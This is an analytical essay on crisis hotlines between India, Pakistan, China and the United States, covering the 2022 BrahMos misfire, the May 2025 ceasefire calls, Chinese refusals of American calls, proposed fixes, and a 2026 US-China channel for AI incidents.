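India, Pakistan and China all have nuclear weapons, and India has fought both neighbours over land that each side claims. India's best-known military hotline connects its director general of military operations (DGMO), the general who runs operations from army headquarters, with his Pakistani counterpart.

In August 2005 the two governments agreed to upgrade this line and open another between their foreign secretaries, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). In February 2021 the two generals used the DGMO line to arrange a ceasefire in Kashmir. The line's stated purpose is to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding", as quoted in APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications*. About a year after the ceasefire, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and apparently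 didn't use the line.

### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake during an inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, Pakistani radar picked up the missile at 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time, 104 kilometres inside India, flying southwest at more than twice the speed of sound. It turned northwest, crossed the border at 6:46 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It damaged property but hurt nobody, and Pakistani officials later said it was unarmed.

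The missile crashed four minutes after crossing the border, which left almost no time for a hotline call to help, but a call could have influenced what Pakistan did next. The Pakistani air force grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), Pakistan also prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. The article also reports that Indian air force officials shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches but that India did not use the hotline, which would mean the hotline played no part in Pakistan's restraint.

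Pakistan made the incident public on 10 March. India acknowledged it the next day, blamed a "technical malfunction" and called it "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Unnamed Indian officials told the press that India had informed Pakistan much earlier, but Pakistan denied this. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Islamabad think tank CASS, is fiercely critical of India but fairly points out that no official Indian statement mentioned such a message.

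India's explanation then changed. According to Janes, in August 2022 the air force blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure and dismissed them. According to Swarajya, the air force later told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box, and that the convoy commander should have made sure they were disconnected before the launcher moved.

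On 12 March, Pakistan rejected India's "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*, 2022). In August it complained that India had neither responded to this demand nor explained why it took so long to admit the launch. The article from CASS questioned whether the launch was an accident. A call in the first few minutes might have been more convincing than a statement two days later, because India would have described the missile's path before knowing what Pakistani radar had detected, and Pakistan could have checked that description against its radar data.

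### The missile agreement and the missing call

India and Pakistan already had an agreement to notify each other of missile tests, but it didn't apply to the BrahMos, which is a cruise missile. *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, signed in October 2005 and published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, covers flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea. Ballistic missiles climb under power and then mostly coast to their targets, whereas cruise missiles fly under power, more like aircraft. Each government must give at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it plans to test, through foreign ministries and embassies rather than the hotline. Test flights must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border.

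In *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, Kimball (2022) contrasts India's 48-hour delay with the notice this agreement requires. The comparison is a little unfair, since India could not have given three days' notice of an accident. Extending the agreement to cruise missiles would be sensible, but it would not have prompted a call on 9 March. The two governments would have needed a rule for reporting stray missiles after launch.

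India may have stayed silent because it was still working out what had happened. Kapil Kak, a retired Indian air vice marshal quoted by APLN, thought the air force chief would have learned of the launch within five minutes, while the missile was still in the air. But the chief might not have known the cause, or whether another missile could follow. A hasty assurance that proved false could have been worse than an hour's silence, but that risk doesn't explain why India stayed silent for two days.

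Embarrassment is another likely reason. Six weeks earlier, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest defence export contract, and it hoped to sell more. The hotline also connects the two armies, but the air force had made the mistake, so the army might have had to report it to Pakistan. These concerns may have made officials more reluctant to approve a call.

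It is harder to tell how much danger India saw at the time. In March 2023 a government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation*. He was defending the dismissal of one of the officers, so he had reason to stress how serious the mistake was. The rush to shut down other missiles is better evidence, because it happened that evening.

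The government responsible for an accident may be the least willing to call, even though it has the most useful information. The record elsewhere is mixed. In Syria in 2016, the Americans didn't know they were bombing the wrong soldiers until a Russian officer told them. In 1984, if a poorly sourced account is right, Moscow promptly reported its own stray missile. India's behaviour three years after the BrahMos accident suggests that responsibility alone doesn't keep a government silent.

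### The calls of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. At 1:05 a.m. on 7 May, India began a 25-minute attack on nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. *How India, Pak Arrived At A Truce* (Jacob, 2025) reports that India's director general of military operations (DGMO) called his Pakistani counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, at 1:30 a.m. to say that India had hit no military targets.

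The call failed to limit the fighting. The Indian DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said that Pakistan had "brusquely turned down" his approach and warned him of a severe response, according to Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor*. The two countries agree on little else about those days, but Pakistan's military spokesman gave a similar account in Dawn's *Pakistan never requested for ceasefire* (2025), saying that Pakistan had told India it would "communicate back only after" it had retaliated.

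Pakistan almost certainly saw the situation as dangerous. It seems to have thought that talking first would let India attack, explain itself and face no consequences, which might encourage India to attack again. The call also drew criticism in India, where the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, accused the foreign minister of informing Pakistan of the operation.

Over the next three days the two sides attacked each other with drones, artillery and finally missiles. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary describes how easily each side could misread the other. Pakistan publicly denied its first drone attack, so the Pakistani public saw India's retaliation as new aggression. On the night of 9 May, US Vice President JD Vance warned Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi that the conflict was likely to get much worse. Hours later, India hit at least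 11 military sites in Pakistan, including an air base near the capital.

The fighting stopped the next day. The following times come from both governments and from Clary's reconstruction, converted to Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's:

- 8:45 a.m.: Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, tells Pakistan's foreign minister that India will stop if Pakistan does, by Pakistan's account.
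- 9:15 a.m.: The Pakistani DGMO calls Ghai, who doesn't pick up. India says he was in meetings.
- Shortly after noon: Pakistan repeats its request through its diplomats in New Delhi.
- 1:15 p.m.: The two generals speak briefly.
- 3:35 p.m.: They speak again and agree to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air.
- 5:00 p.m.: The ceasefire takes effect.
- 5:25 p.m.: President Trump announces it and says that the United States mediated.

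India rejects Trump's description. Modi told Trump that the two militaries had arranged the halt directly, at Pakistan's request, according to the *English Translation of Foreign Secretary's statement on the telephone conversation* (Consulate General of India, San Francisco, 2025). Pakistan denies that it asked for a ceasefire and calls the American role "crucial" (Pakistan's foreign ministry, *Statement by the Spokesperson regarding claims in Indian media*, 2025).

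The two accounts conflict less than they seem. S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, told parliament that other countries had phoned on 10 May to say Pakistan was ready to stop fighting. India replied that the request had to come from Pakistan over the DGMO line, according to The Week's *At no stage in conversation with US was there any linkage* (2025). So outsiders passed on Pakistan's willingness, and the generals then settled the terms. If both governments' times are right, Rubio's call came half an hour before Pakistan first tried the hotline, which suggests that he prompted it. But each government had reason to choose times that suited its story, and Pakistan published its time almost six weeks later.

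Clary gives the United States a major role in the ceasefire but also credits the previous night's military pressure. He notes that Rubio may have presented the ceasefire to Pakistan as India's idea. That would explain how each government could believe the other had asked first.

The hotline was still useful because India has long opposed outside mediation in its disputes with Pakistan, and a call between generals let it accept a ceasefire that other countries had helped to arrange. The arrangement put Pakistan at a disadvantage, because India could then say that Pakistan had asked to stop. Ghai repeated the point on the first anniversary of the conflict, according to Punjab Kesari's *‘Pakistan requested to stop’* (2026). In the next crisis, each side may wait for the other to call so that nobody can accuse it of begging.

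The ceasefire also required further hotline contact. On 11 May India sent a message complaining of violations, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The follow-up conversation on 12 May started about five hours late, reportedly because Pakistan wanted to discuss matters beyond the generals' military mandate.

| Episode | Did both see danger? | Did both expect talking to help? | Did they use the line? | What followed |
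|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray missile, March 2022 | Pakistan did; India probably did | India apparently not enough to call | Reportedly not | A Pakistani alert of nearly five days; no clash |
| After the Indian strikes, 7 May 2025 | Yes | India did; Pakistan wanted to retaliate first | Yes, but Pakistan turned India down | Three more days of fighting |
| Ceasefire, 10 May 2025 | Yes | Yes, though India didn't take the first call | Yes | The fighting stopped, after some violations |

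The calls of 7 and 10 May are useful to compare because the hotline and the two armies were the same. Neither government had adopted the other's values between the calls, and Pakistan still hadn't accepted India's account of the terrorist attack. But by 10 May Pakistan had retaliated, so talking no longer looked like submission, and the fighting had become much more dangerous. It isn't possible to say which change mattered more.

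India's conduct in 2016 and 2025 also helps to explain its silence in 2022. In 2025 it called within minutes of an attack it had ordered, and in 2016 it told Pakistan's DGMO about raids into Pakistani-held territory less than a day after carrying them out. It had prepared its message both times. APLN draws a similar distinction between the planned statements of 2016 and the improvised ones after the BrahMos accident. Governments may therefore explain deliberate actions faster than mistakes, although a hotline is usually more useful after a mistake. A short message drafted in advance, and an officer with standing permission to send it, might help.

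### The border lines with China

At least six hotlines connect Indian and Chinese commanders along the Line of Actual Control, the countries' disputed frontier, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. The officers command brigades (a few thousand soldiers) and battalions (several hundred), and can call at once about a patrol or other "irritant". Jamestown describes these as the only Chinese hotlines that work without a 48-hour response period. China's hotlines with the United States need approval at several stages.

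The subject of the calls probably makes the difference. A battalion commander who calls about a patrol can describe something both sides can see, and either commander may be able to pull soldiers back. The call implies nothing about the wider relationship, and few people need to know about it. This also makes success hard to measure, because disputes that officers settle by telephone rarely make the news.

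The failures are much easier to see. On 15 June 2020, after weeks of clashes at several places along the frontier, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley in the western Himalayas. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. Senior commanders from the two armies had met in person on 6 June to arrange a withdrawal, so the armies were already discussing the danger of such a clash.

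The Galwan clash shows that regular contact doesn't guarantee safety, but it is weak evidence against the hotlines. Some of the six hotlines didn't exist yet, including the one in north Sikkim, which the two armies opened in August 2021. The fight was also over who had the right to be in the valley, which local officers have no authority to settle. A hotline can help two commanders separate their patrols if both are willing to move, but not if each has orders to hold the same ground.

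Both sides still kept to their 1996 agreement not to open fire near the line that night. Neither used firearms, and according to the Stimson Center, most of the dead died from blows, falls or the cold. Schelling thought rivals could keep simple rules of this sort without bargaining, and the rule against guns may have done more to contain the fight than any conversation.

The Indian and Chinese armies opened the Sikkim line little more than a year after their deadliest clash in decades, when relations were still very poor. This supports the idea that low-level lines need less political agreement than lines between leaders or ministers. The DGMO line between India and Pakistan also supports it. In May 2025 the generals spoke while the two countries' national security advisers had no direct contact, according to Pakistan's military.

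But political decisions still affect calls between military officers. Pakistan refused to talk on 7 May until it had retaliated, and Clary thinks Ghai probably missed the first call on 10 May because New Delhi was still deciding what he should say. A ceasefire was too important for the generals to decide alone. The Himalayan lines need less approval mainly because they deal with smaller matters, and if a patrol dispute becomes a national crisis, calls about it will probably need approval from the capitals too.

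## American calls and Chinese silence, 1998 to 2026

Indian and Chinese battalion commanders can call each other about a patrol without waiting two days. China's links with the United States connect presidents and defence ministries, and in several crises American officials have tried to talk to their Chinese counterparts and found nobody willing.

The two governments began negotiating the presidential link, their first, after their 1996 confrontation over Taiwan. *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022) quotes President Clinton as saying in 1997 that the link would make it "easier to confer at a moment's notice". The American secretary of state and the Chinese foreign minister announced it in April 1998.

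A line between the defence ministries took longer. American officials proposed one in the early 2000s, and China put them off for years. In June 2007 Qian Lihua, a general at the Chinese defence ministry, said that the two sides might soon agree and that the hotline would be the ministry's first with a foreign counterpart, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Establishment of U.S.-China Military Hotline a Growing Possibility*. President George W. Bush raised the matter with President Hu Jintao that September, and the Pentagon announced an agreement on 29 February 2008, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. DVIDS's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008) reports that Defence Secretary Robert Gates tested the line in April with a brief call congratulating Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister.

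The ministries added video to this defense telephone link in 2015, and the two governments opened a cybercrime hotline in 2016. They also had a "space hotline" for avoiding satellite collisions, according to The Washington Times (2020).

### How one side asks for a call

Accounts of these links often mention a 48-hour window, which sounds absurd for a crisis line. The rules are a little better than that. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex to one of the 2014 memoranda that the USC US-China Institute has published, sets these terms:

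- For an ordinary call, the side that wants to talk gives 48 hours' notice. Its written request names both speakers, the reason for the call, a preferred time and an alternative.
- In a crisis, it may request a call without advance notice.
- The other side should say yes or no in writing within 24 hours.
- The two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the request.
- If the person requested is unavailable in a crisis, another officer may take the call. Either side may also propose someone of lower rank if the two can't agree on a time.
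- If the link is down, they should consider an ordinary, insecure line.

Communication could be slow even if both sides complied fully with the annex. It allows a day just to accept or refuse a conversation, whereas Johnson and Kosygin exchanged six messages in about three hours on 10 June 1967. The annex is also voluntary and permits refusal, so Wei Fenghe may not have broken the procedure when he declined to speak to Lloyd Austin about the balloon in 2023.

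The annex also asks the two ministries to review all proposed calls once a year and discuss the circumstances of each. The review resembles the annual meetings where American and Soviet naval officers went over their incidents, and would be a natural place to discuss why a call had failed.

### Six attempts to talk

The table draws mainly on Freeman and McFarland.

| Episode | What the Americans tried | How China responded | Reason given, then or later |
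|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts | Displeasure, by Jamestown's interpretation |
| Aircraft collision near Hainan, 2001 | Ambassador Joseph Prueher called the foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours | A show of resolve, according to a Chinese scholar |
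| Seized underwater drone, 2016 | The American crew radioed the Chinese ship | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them | Unclear |
| Fear of an American attack, autumn 2020 | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart | The counterpart took the call | China wanted to know what the Americans intended |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Austin and Milley both tried their counterparts | Neither got through | Protest against the visit |
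| Balloon, February 2023 | Austin asked to speak to Wei | Wei declined | Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere" |

The length of the silence in 2001 is uncertain. Morris and Marcrum write that China answered no calls for 24 hours, and they quote John Keefe, who worked at the American embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". Freeman and McFarland give 12 hours, but the two figures may refer to different calls.

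The table shows fewer unanswered hotline calls than the American complaint suggests. In 2001 nobody used the presidential link, and in 2016 the Americans apparently didn't try the defense telephone link. Only the last three episodes could have tested the defense link, and China answered the call in one of them.

Routine calls are missing too, although Morris and Marcrum say the two militaries make them regularly. In August 2020 American officials in the Pacific were routinely holding video calls with their Chinese counterparts, according to The Washington Times. So the equipment worked and the Chinese military knew how to use it, but it mostly declined to talk in a crisis. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy at President Biden's National Security Council, said these hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms".

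### Contacts since 2023

Beijing suspended the hotline after Pelosi's visit. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made little use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that month that regional commanders would resume telephone calls. A Pentagon statement shows that Austin and the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, were still discussing when to start the calls when they met in Singapore the following year. Admiral Samuel Paparo finally spoke by video with the head of China's Southern Theater Command in September 2024.

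The Watch judged that such talks hadn't produced a reliable crisis link. It quotes Campbell, who wrote in October 2025 that China had resisted "even basic rules of the road".

Pete Hegseth, the Trump administration's defence secretary, met Dong in Malaysia in October 2025 and announced in early November that the two countries would set up channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Two months later, Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect.

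There has been more activity since then than they expected. In the summer of 2026 Smith, a Pentagon official, spoke at the Chinese embassy's celebration of the Chinese army's anniversary and described "repairing a once-broken" military channel (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). Around the end of that summer Paparo met in Canada with General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Beijing said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The same list includes the channel for AI incidents.

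On 2 and 3 November the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington, led by Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of China. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they agreed practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth. The group first met in October 2020, so it has missed some years.

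By early December the memorandum was still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. Kommersant, summarising the South China Morning Post's sources, reports that Beijing is keen on the agreement, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover.

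Washington is rarely the slower party, but China's enthusiasm for a memorandum is weak evidence that it will answer the telephone. Freeman and McFarland show that China often negotiates new mechanisms after a quarrel to mend relations. It did so after the Taiwan confrontation of 1996, the American indictment of Chinese hackers in 2014 and the many disputes of 2020. No crisis comparable to the balloon incident appears to have tested the contacts restored since 2023.

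### Whether Beijing saw danger

Four explanations for the silence recur in the literature: Beijing saw little danger, it feared emboldening the Americans, it gained leverage by waiting, or its officers lacked permission to speak. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each fits. Beijing did answer in 2020, so the test for that year is whether an explanation can account for the answer.

| Episode | Little danger | Fear of emboldening | Leverage | No permission |
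|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Unclear | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit |
| Collision, 2001 | Unclear | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Underwater drone, 2016 | Good fit | Good fit | Partial fit | Partial fit |
| Milley's call, 2020 | Good fit | Only if fear of war outweighed it | Good fit | Good fit, if leaders approved the call |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Poor fit | Partial fit | Partial fit | Partial fit |
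| Balloon, 2023 | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit | Explains a delay better than a refusal |

The Jamestown Foundation favours the first explanation. In its 2024 study of Chinese writings on hotlines, it concludes that Beijing doesn't respond when its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation, and responds when they are worried. Taken alone, this reasoning is circular, because it infers the leaders' worry from the response that the worry is supposed to explain.

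Separate evidence shows that in 2020, at least, Chinese officials feared President Trump might start a military crisis before the November election, an "October surprise". The Pentagon learned of their fears partly through Track II dialogue, the regular talks between unofficial experts from rival countries. Milley was then able to tell his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that no attack was coming.

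Freeman and McFarland compare this call with the balloon call. The Americans placed both calls, about 27 months apart, and Xi led China throughout. Relations were bad both times. During 2020 the two governments had quarrelled over COVID-19, China had expelled American journalists, and the United States had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. Hostility alone therefore can't explain China's silence in 2023. The obvious difference is that in 2020 China thought an American attack might be imminent, whereas in 2023 the United States had already shot down the balloon.

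Unfortunately, several other things changed as well:

- **Preparation.** The working group held its first meeting on 28 and 29 October 2020 and agreed on the importance of "timely communication during a crisis", according to Defense-Aerospace. Milley called on 30 October. By February 2023, many of the regular military contacts had been suspended for six months.
- **Rank.** Milley was a general calling a general. Austin was a civilian asking for a minister.
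- **Publicity.** Milley's call stayed secret for most of a year, while the balloon was on live television.
- **Purpose.** Milley had information that China badly wanted. Austin was calling about something the United States had already done, and China was protesting against it.

The Pelosi visit helps to distinguish between these explanations. Milley tried to call again in August 2022 and failed, so a call from a general wasn't enough. It is also implausible that Beijing thought the situation harmless, since Chinese forces held large live-fire exercises around Taiwan that week. Freeman and McFarland quote American officials who described the episode as "watching two trains on a collision path", with neither side wanting a war and each sure of its right to proceed.

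The difference between 2020 and 2022 may be how much a call could tell Beijing. In 2020 Chinese leaders didn't know what Trump intended, but in 2022 they knew where Pelosi was going, and an American general could neither cancel the trip nor tell them much more about it. Under the earlier rule for answering, p was high in both cases, but r, the share of the danger that talking might remove, was high only in 2020. Johnson's message about the Liberty in 1967 fits this pattern, because it told Moscow something it didn't know and could check.

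Milley's reassurance worked even though a government planning a surprise attack would have said the same thing. China presumably had other evidence that no attack was coming, such as the absence of American preparations. The unofficial contacts may also have helped, by letting the Chinese hear similar answers from people who weren't speaking for the government.

### What silence can win

Some Chinese authors write openly about the uses of silence. In a 2024 article that Jamestown translated, Wang Xue of Nanjing University says that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve", and that the pressure this creates is meant to prevent accidental escalation. This complicates Jamestown's own conclusion. If Wang is right, Beijing may leave a call unanswered because it sees a danger and thinks silence is the better way to reduce it.

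The Chinese military's textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, in the 2020 edition quoted by Morris and Marcrum, tells officers to "grasp the art of communication" by revealing what is necessary, concealing the rest, and choosing the channel and timing with care. The book also recommends military coercion in a crisis and, if the enemy doesn't yield, a small battle to prevent a larger one. Morris and Marcrum conclude that Beijing uses hotlines to signal resolve, assign blame and stall while it improves its bargaining position.

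The quoted passages don't fully support that harsh a reading, since they also call communication important and ask for some transparency. A textbook also doesn't record what leaders decided in any particular crisis. But an officer who has learned to plan the timing of every disclosure will be uncomfortable with a hotline that requires an immediate answer.

Leverage explains China's silence best in 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided and the American plane landed on Hainan with its crew. China held the crew and aircraft that Washington wanted back, so it could wait. In 1999 Washington was in the wrong and eager to apologise, so Beijing also risked little by delaying. Wei's refusal over the balloon looks more like a protest than a bargaining move, because the Americans controlled the place where the balloon fell and the refusal won no obvious concession.

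China has treated smaller neighbours similarly. Jamestown reports that China left calls from the Philippines unanswered during their maritime disputes but agreed to a new naval hotline with Vietnam when relations were good. The unanswered calls count against Hu Bo's argument that China is less open because it is the weaker power, since China is much stronger than the Philippines.

Weakness may matter more for nuclear weapons. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, quoted by Freeman and McFarland, says that Beijing puts "building its retaliatory capability" ahead of reassurance and risk reduction, and keeps a high level of secrecy. A country with a smaller arsenal may want its rival to be unsure how much of that arsenal would survive an attack. That is a reason for officers to be careful about what they say on a hotline, but it hardly justifies refusing to discuss a balloon.

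### Who may answer

The remaining explanation concerns permission more than strategy. Morris and Marcrum say that senior Chinese officers can't speak to a foreign military in a crisis until Communist Party leaders have approved what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that the Chinese system is designed to pass information down more easily than up, and that a junior official who talked directly to a foreign government could face charges of foreign influence. So nobody wants to speak until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

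The defence minister isn't necessarily much freer. Jamestown notes that Dong Jun did not sit on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, so his job was largely military diplomacy. An American defence secretary who calls him reaches someone with a similar title but far less power. Jamestown also breaks a call into four steps (the request, the agreement to talk, the scheduling and the conversation), and each needs approval.

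These are mostly outsiders' accounts, but they fit the 12-hour delay of 2001 well. They fit Belgrade less well, because Clinton was calling China's top leader, Jiang, though Jiang may still have wanted his colleagues' agreement. They can't fully explain the balloon either, because somebody in Beijing had evidently decided to refuse Austin's call by the time the defence ministry published its reason for doing so.

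The Himalayan hotlines show that Chinese officers can answer quickly when they have standing permission and the subject is narrow enough. Milley's call suggests that approval can come in time if both sides know roughly what they will discuss.

The Americans have a milder version of this problem. Morris and Marcrum warn that the National Security Council might have too few staff to coordinate the Pentagon, the State Department, the embassy in Beijing and the Pacific command in a crisis. They recommend a clear chain of command that officials can rehearse. If Beijing did answer promptly, the American caller would need an agreed message to deliver.

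### "Seatbelts for speeders"

Freeman and McFarland use this phrase for the Chinese suspicion that hotlines make the United States more reckless, the emboldening effect discussed earlier. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly says that Chinese leaders fear effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", particularly surveillance flights close to the coast.

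Freeman and McFarland, like Jamestown, describe what Chinese leaders think without quoting a Chinese leader saying it. The Chinese writers in Jamestown's study come close. Hu Bo writes that great powers always have two purposes in managing a crisis. One is to prevent incidents, and the other is to restrain the adversary with little effort while keeping their own forces free to act. Anyone who believes this will wonder which purpose the Americans have in mind when they propose another hotline. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of China's National Defence University write that such measures can't resolve the "deeper or more fundamental contradictions" between two countries. Their article deals partly with nuclear trust between America and Russia, so it is weaker evidence about calls between Washington and Beijing.

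The Chinese case is stronger than American officials tend to acknowledge. American ships and aircraft operate near China far more than Chinese ones operate near the United States, so making encounters safer mainly benefits the United States, which chooses to have them. China would rather have fewer encounters. Suppose that 20 American surveillance flights a year each carry a 1% chance of a serious clash. A hotline that halves the risk per flight and a cut to ten flights would both reduce the expected number of clashes a year from 0.2 to 0.1, but only the cut would also reduce surveillance off China's coast. *Science of Military Strategy* argues more generally that smart crisis management means avoiding unfavourable crises rather than intervening after they break out.

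Beijing extends this argument to the whole relationship. According to Freeman and McFarland, it regards American attention to crisis links as a distraction from what it sees as the underlying problem, Washington's refusal to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and respect its "core interests". In this view, when the United States asks for a better hotline while selling weapons to Taiwan and flying along the Chinese coast, it is asking China to help manage the consequences of American actions.

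Washington isn't entirely consistent either. When the Americans break off contact in protest, as they did with Moscow in 1985 and 2014, they don't usually see it as a failure to understand crisis management. Some American officials also distrust hotlines. The Washington Times reported in 2020 that American military and intelligence officials feared a new crisis line with China could be used for attack or deception.

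The American reply is that the flights will continue anyway. The United States considers them lawful and has flown them through decades of Chinese objections. On this view, China's unreliable answers over 25 years haven't stopped the flights, and its silence puts its own pilots, one of whom died in the 2001 collision, in more danger. Nobody has shown that the United States would have flown even more missions with a dependable hotline, though it is possible.

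Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, also pointed to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow kept their lines working despite deep hostility. In Fox News' *Chinese Communist Party turning US communications ‘on and off’*, he conceded that this was "not a perfect analogy", but asked whether the United States and China had to go through a dangerous crisis before Beijing saw the benefit of talking. In a speech at the Chinese embassy, Smith asked more gently that contact endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics".

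The seatbelt argument also explains two of the six episodes poorly. The Belgrade episode did not involve an American patrol near China. In 2023 the intruder was a Chinese balloon over the United States, so a conversation about it could hardly have encouraged American flights near China. Beijing may have a general policy of not rewarding American calls, whatever they are about, but that would not explain why it answered in 2020. Most likely, Chinese leaders do fear emboldening the United States, which makes them reluctant to take any call, but in 2020 they were frightened enough to answer anyway.

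Chinese officials say that communication prevents miscalculation. When the two militaries agreed on rules for air encounters in 2015, Zhang Junshe, a Chinese naval researcher, said the rules would help to avoid misunderstandings, according to China Daily's *China, US seal deals on defense* (2015). So Beijing accepts the 2023 workshop's second condition in general but still turns down particular calls.

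### Proposed repairs

The most specific proposal is a text-only hotline. Christian Ruhl, who sorted the 1967 messages by purpose, argues that the infrastructure for text would be easier to protect from damage during a conflict. The system could also acknowledge a message without a formal reply. Freeman and McFarland think this would suit the Chinese hierarchy, because a lower-ranking official could confirm that a message had arrived without committing the government to anything.

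Text would also make silence less effective, since officials can read a message they don't intend to answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conversation is worth 50 units and a call has a 0.2 chance of leading to one, for an expected value of 10. If officials would read nine out of ten texts, a text that is read needs to be worth only about 11 units, or 22% of a conversation, for texting to do better.

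An automatic acknowledgement shows only that a machine received the message. If an officer has to press a button, the sender learns that a person has seen the message, but the officer may hesitate to press it for the same reasons that officers hesitate to answer the telephone. Neither kind of acknowledgement obliges anyone to act, as the Americans found with the underwater drone.

A modest version may be possible under the existing rules. The 2015 annex already requires a written request that states the reason for the call. If the Americans included the essential facts, such as what had happened and what their forces would do next, the message would reach Beijing even if the minister declined to talk.

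Other proposals would change who does the talking. Hu Bo favours a hotline between regional commanders, and Liu Mei, another Chinese researcher, has called for one between the coast guards. Jamestown suggests involving political commissars, the party officials who share command of Chinese units. This might help because commissars represent the party, though a crisis over Taiwan would presumably still go to the top leadership.

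Morris and Marcrum want Washington to treat crisis communication as part of deterrence and use it to signal resolve, rather than add another hotline. This seems likely to make matters worse, since each side might then dismiss the other's report of a genuine accident. Their suggestion that the two militaries compare their definitions of a crisis is more promising, and the working group's name now includes "prevention", which Chinese military writing on crises stresses.

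Freeman and McFarland prefer channels that are too routine or unofficial for Beijing to cancel in a dispute. They propose a nonpartisan American coordinator who would stay on when administrations change, and low-profile meetings like those of the 1950s. The United States and China didn't recognise each other then, and by some counts President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times. Their officials kept meeting, and although the talks were reportedly little more than structured shouting matches, historians give them some credit for reducing the risk of war.

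They also want more support for Track II dialogue, such as the meetings of retired American and Chinese generals and admirals once known as the Sanya Dialogue. They have a personal interest, since both worked at the congressionally funded US Institute of Peace before it closed. But Milley's call is good evidence for their view, because it was the only crisis call in the table that China readily took, and it came after unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon what China was afraid of.

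## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

In September 2026, trade talks between the United States and China led to an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. These are events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or action that nobody ordered. By early December the two governments had published very little about how the channel would work, and no use of it was publicly known.

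President Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and the two sides met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had not held a second round of AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During that visit, he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

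Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said after that summit that the two sides would also discuss, probably within four to eight weeks, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report this in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The talks began about four months later. National Business Daily reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them in New York during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the follow-up work would also go through the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

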